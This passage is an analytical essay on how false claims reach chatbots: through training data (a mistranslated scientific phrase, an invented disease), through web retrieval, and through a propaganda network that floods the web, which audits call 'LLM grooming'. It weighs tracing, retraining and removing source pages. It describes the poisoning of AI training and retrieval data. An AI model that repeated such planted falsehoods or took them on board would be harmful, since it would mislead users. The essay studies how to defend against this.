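*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) adds a second likely cause, mistranslation from Farsi. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. Two Iranian papers used "vegetative" instead of "scanning" in English text in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. By April 2025, "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in 22 papers.

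To test whether models had learned the nonsense phrase, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. After comparing what they knew about each model's training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

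They inferred this without searching the models' training data. GPT-3 is also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, so it could have memorised a rare phrase that a smaller model would miss. And a model that completes a sentence with the phrase might not assert that the technique exists if someone asked.

All the known repairs were to the scientific literature. Springer Nature retracted one paper, Elsevier corrected another, and a screening tool now flags the phrase in new articles. A developer could find the phrase in a corpus by exact matching, but Snoswell and colleagues warn that a keyword filter would also delete articles about the mistake, including their own. The 1959 article contains no error, so it needs a better scan rather than deletion.

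### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania" to show students how false information reaches a chatbot. Its supposed symptoms are sore eyes and pink eyelids from too much screen time. Starting in early 2024, her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

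The falsehood's origin is certain here because the team made up the disease, but how it reached the chatbots is uncertain. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström points to Common Crawl, but this is unlikely for the earliest answers. Chatbots repeated the claim within months of its first appearance, and developers usually need longer than that to collect a corpus, train a model and release it. A chatbot with web search could have found the blog posts almost at once. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to show whether the claim came from training data or web search.

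One of the papers, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), was on the preprint server from 6 May 2024 until its withdrawal on 10 April 2026, and any crawl in those 23 months could have collected it. In the meantime, a peer-reviewed article cited the disease as an emerging condition, which gave the claim a more respectable source. Withdrawing the preprint does not change that article or any model already trained on the text.

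### When the false text comes from a search

Deleting training data can't stop a chatbot from repeating a page it has just retrieved. All the major chatbots now offer web search, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, but they are inconsistent about when they use it.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots' accuracy depends on search. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages. In a comparison, accuracy was 89–97% with search on and 51–61% with it off.

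Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5% of the 1,497 errors. In 38.8%, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it relied on a page about the same subject with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a search found English pages that put the figure at 10–12%. Three language models sorted the errors and all agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. The questions also concerned events after the models' training had ended, so search mattered more than it would for questions about older subjects.

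A developer who wants to correct a false answer must first find out whether it came from the model's memory or from a retrieved page. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this distinction from a model's internal state. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name in each one without seeing it. They removed the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them. This produced at least 24,000 labelled examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

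The best probe had a macro-F1 of 0.96, which is the average of its F1 scores for the two sources. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so most of the signal came from the model's internal state. One version of the probe also classified 92% to over 99% of answers correctly on two other question sets. Its score fell to between 0.77 and 0.81 when the text contradicted what the model had learned, and to 0.72 when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage.

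The probe shows a developer whether to search the training data or the retrieved pages, but not which document to look for. It also works best on answers that are names, and each model needs its own probe. Outsiders can't use it on a closed chatbot because they can't access the model's internal state. A developer who logs retrieved pages often doesn't need the probe, because they can check whether any page states the falsehood and ask the question again with search off.

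### Propaganda sites and missing news

The best-known audits of chatbots and propaganda concern the Pravda network, about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The finding raised fears of "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with falsehoods so that models will learn or retrieve them.

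*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this explanation. Its researchers tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found that 5% of 416 answers supported false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, often with a warning. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute chatbots' citations of these sites mainly to data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered.

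All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites answered narrow questions, which fits the data-void explanation. But only three of the 13 questions were broad, so even if question type made no difference, only about eight of the 34 would have answered broad ones. The two explanations are also compatible, because a propaganda network can fill a gap on purpose. Neither audit shows what the models had learned in training.

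Later audits gave very different rates. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers ten chatbots, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers eleven. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage.

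| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Pravda network claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Over 28% |
| Demos, July 2026 | One organisation's false claims | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including contested claims |

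The choice of questions probably explains much of the range, so none of these figures is an estimate of how often ordinary users see propaganda. NewsGuard's 35% was nearly double its figure of 18% a year earlier, but The Decoder notes that refusals fell from 31% to zero in that time, as chatbots gained live search. With refusals left out, the false-statement rate still rose, but by less, from 26% (18 in 69) to 35%.

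Developers can respond to retrieved falsehoods without retraining the model. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites that search tools should exclude, and DuckDuckGo told reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that it continuously fixes answers after users flag them. But excluding sites does not fill a data void. The chatbot would still need reliable reporting on the subject to retrieve something true.

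### What tracing and retraining would cost

Outsiders usually can't trace falsehoods that come from training data. Snoswell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and many other developers don't disclose exactly what their models trained on, and copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct the data. Developers have access to their own data, but have to pay for the computing needed to trace falsehoods to it.

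OLMo-2-32B allows a rough estimate because its size and training data are public. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. One pass over the 4.6 trillion tokens would therefore take

6 × 32 billion × 4.6 trillion ≈ 8.8 × 10²³ operations

Influence methods need a gradient for every document, and computing one takes about as much computation as training on that document. Scoring the whole corpus therefore takes roughly as much computation as training the model once. The table's estimates are based on the corpus's average page length and an assumed processor that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

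| Task | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score 200 pages found by a text search | About 2 minutes | Under $0.10 |
| Score all 3.2 billion documents | 613,000 hours | $1.2 million |
| Retrain once | 613,000 hours | $1.2 million |
| Retrain five times with the suspect pages and five times without | 6.1 million hours | $12 million |

Storage adds to the cost. The index that Chang and colleagues built took up 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens, so at the same rate this corpus would need about 2,500 terabytes. The cost estimate also leaves out post-training, testing and failed runs, and a larger commercial model would cost more.

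At these prices, retraining a model just to remove one falsehood is not worthwhile. But developers train new models regularly, and leaving 200 pages out of a run that is already planned costs almost nothing. They can also collect the documents behind thousands of falsehoods and leave them all out at once. Their main expenses are then finding the pages and checking the result.

Falsehoods are getting harder to trace because developers also train on synthetic text, including web pages that a language model has rewritten. A rewritten page about the Tarrow Bridge forger could repeat the story in different words, so deleting the original page would leave the claim in the corpus. Developers could record which page each rewrite came from, but they have no such record for text that other people generate with chatbots and post online.

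Each crawl can also bring in new copies of the claim, from republished articles or even from comment sections, which Graf and colleagues found can get past a corpus's filters. A list of deleted web addresses won't catch these copies, so the developer would have to search every new crawl for the claim.

### Who decides what is false?

Before Elsevier corrected the paper containing "vegetative electron microscopy", a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". If specialists can disagree about a meaningless phrase, a developer will struggle with disputes over wars or elections. GDI's audit counts contested claims together with false ones, which may be reasonable for measuring a risk, but deleting text by the same rule would remove one side of unsettled arguments.

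Whether other claims are true depends on a date or a definition. The two figures for Indian sailors came from different times and covered different groups, so both could be right. Books from before 2006 call Pluto the ninth planet, and a model without them would be worse at explaining why astronomers changed the definition. Historians need wartime propaganda and discredited medical theories, so a model that helps them must be trained on some of both.

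Satire and hoaxes are also difficult because they can contain the evidence that they are false. The papers on bixonimania, an invented disease, thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one included an explicit statement that it was made up. The chatbots repeated the claims about the disease without the disclaimer. Deleting the paper would prevent that error but also remove the evidence of the hoax, whereas labeling it could prevent the error and keep the evidence.

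Deletion could also make a model easier to mislead. When Suzgun and colleagues added false details to their news questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false details 64% of the time. These models had not had any training data deleted, but they too were answering questions about events they had not trained on. Kanaan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on genuine notices became more willing to act on false ones. A model that has never read about the forger might accept the story from the first user who mentions it, unless the corpus still contains the debunkings.

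### Where removal makes sense

Removal is easiest to defend for mass-produced text from a known source. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Pravda network publishes nothing original and gathers its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A developer could exclude the network's 150 sites without judging each claim, and would lose little information because the sites hold copies. Historians could still find the originals. Excluding the sites would also benefit every model later trained on the corpus, whereas editing a model repairs only that model.

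The case for tracing is much weaker when the target is a single false claim in a deployed model. Correcting or editing the model is faster and cheaper, and if the claim comes from a retrieved page, excluding that page from search is better.

Another objection is that nobody outside the company can tell which documents a developer has left out of a closed corpus, or appeal the decision, whereas readers can see and dispute a published correction. Developers could publish a list of excluded sites with the reasons for each, but propagandists would then know which sites to abandon.
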